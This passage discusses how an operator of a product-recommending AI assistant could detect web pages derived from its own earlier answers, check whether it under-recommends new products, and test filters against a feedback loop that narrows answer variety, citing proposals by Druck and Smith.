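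Finding self-derived sources (pages based on the assistant's earlier answers) is harder. An AI detector would flag many unrelated pages and miss articles that people wrote from an assistant's list. The operator could instead compare each retrieved page with answers the assistant gave before the page appeared, looking for the same products in the same order or the same unusual wording. Some pages will match by coincidence. The operator could estimate roughly how often this happens by comparing the same answers with pages from before the assistant existed, although the answers may have drawn on those pages. Outsiders can't do this well because they lack the operator's record of past answers.

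The operator could also track how often the assistant recommends products that went on sale in the past year. If 12% of the purifiers that meet shoppers' requirements are new but only 3% of recommendations go to them, the assistant may be recommending them too rarely, though a lack of reviews could be a good reason to recommend them less often. Repeating the test with invented brand names would help show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar brand names.

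Druck and Smith suggest filtering out machine-written pages, removing near-duplicates from search results, or instructing the model to give more varied answers, but they haven't tested whether any of these prevents collapse. An operator could test a filter on the live product by removing suspected self-derived pages from the search results for a randomly chosen half of its monitoring questions. If answers to the other half lost variety faster over the following months, that would be direct evidence that the loop operates outside simulations.
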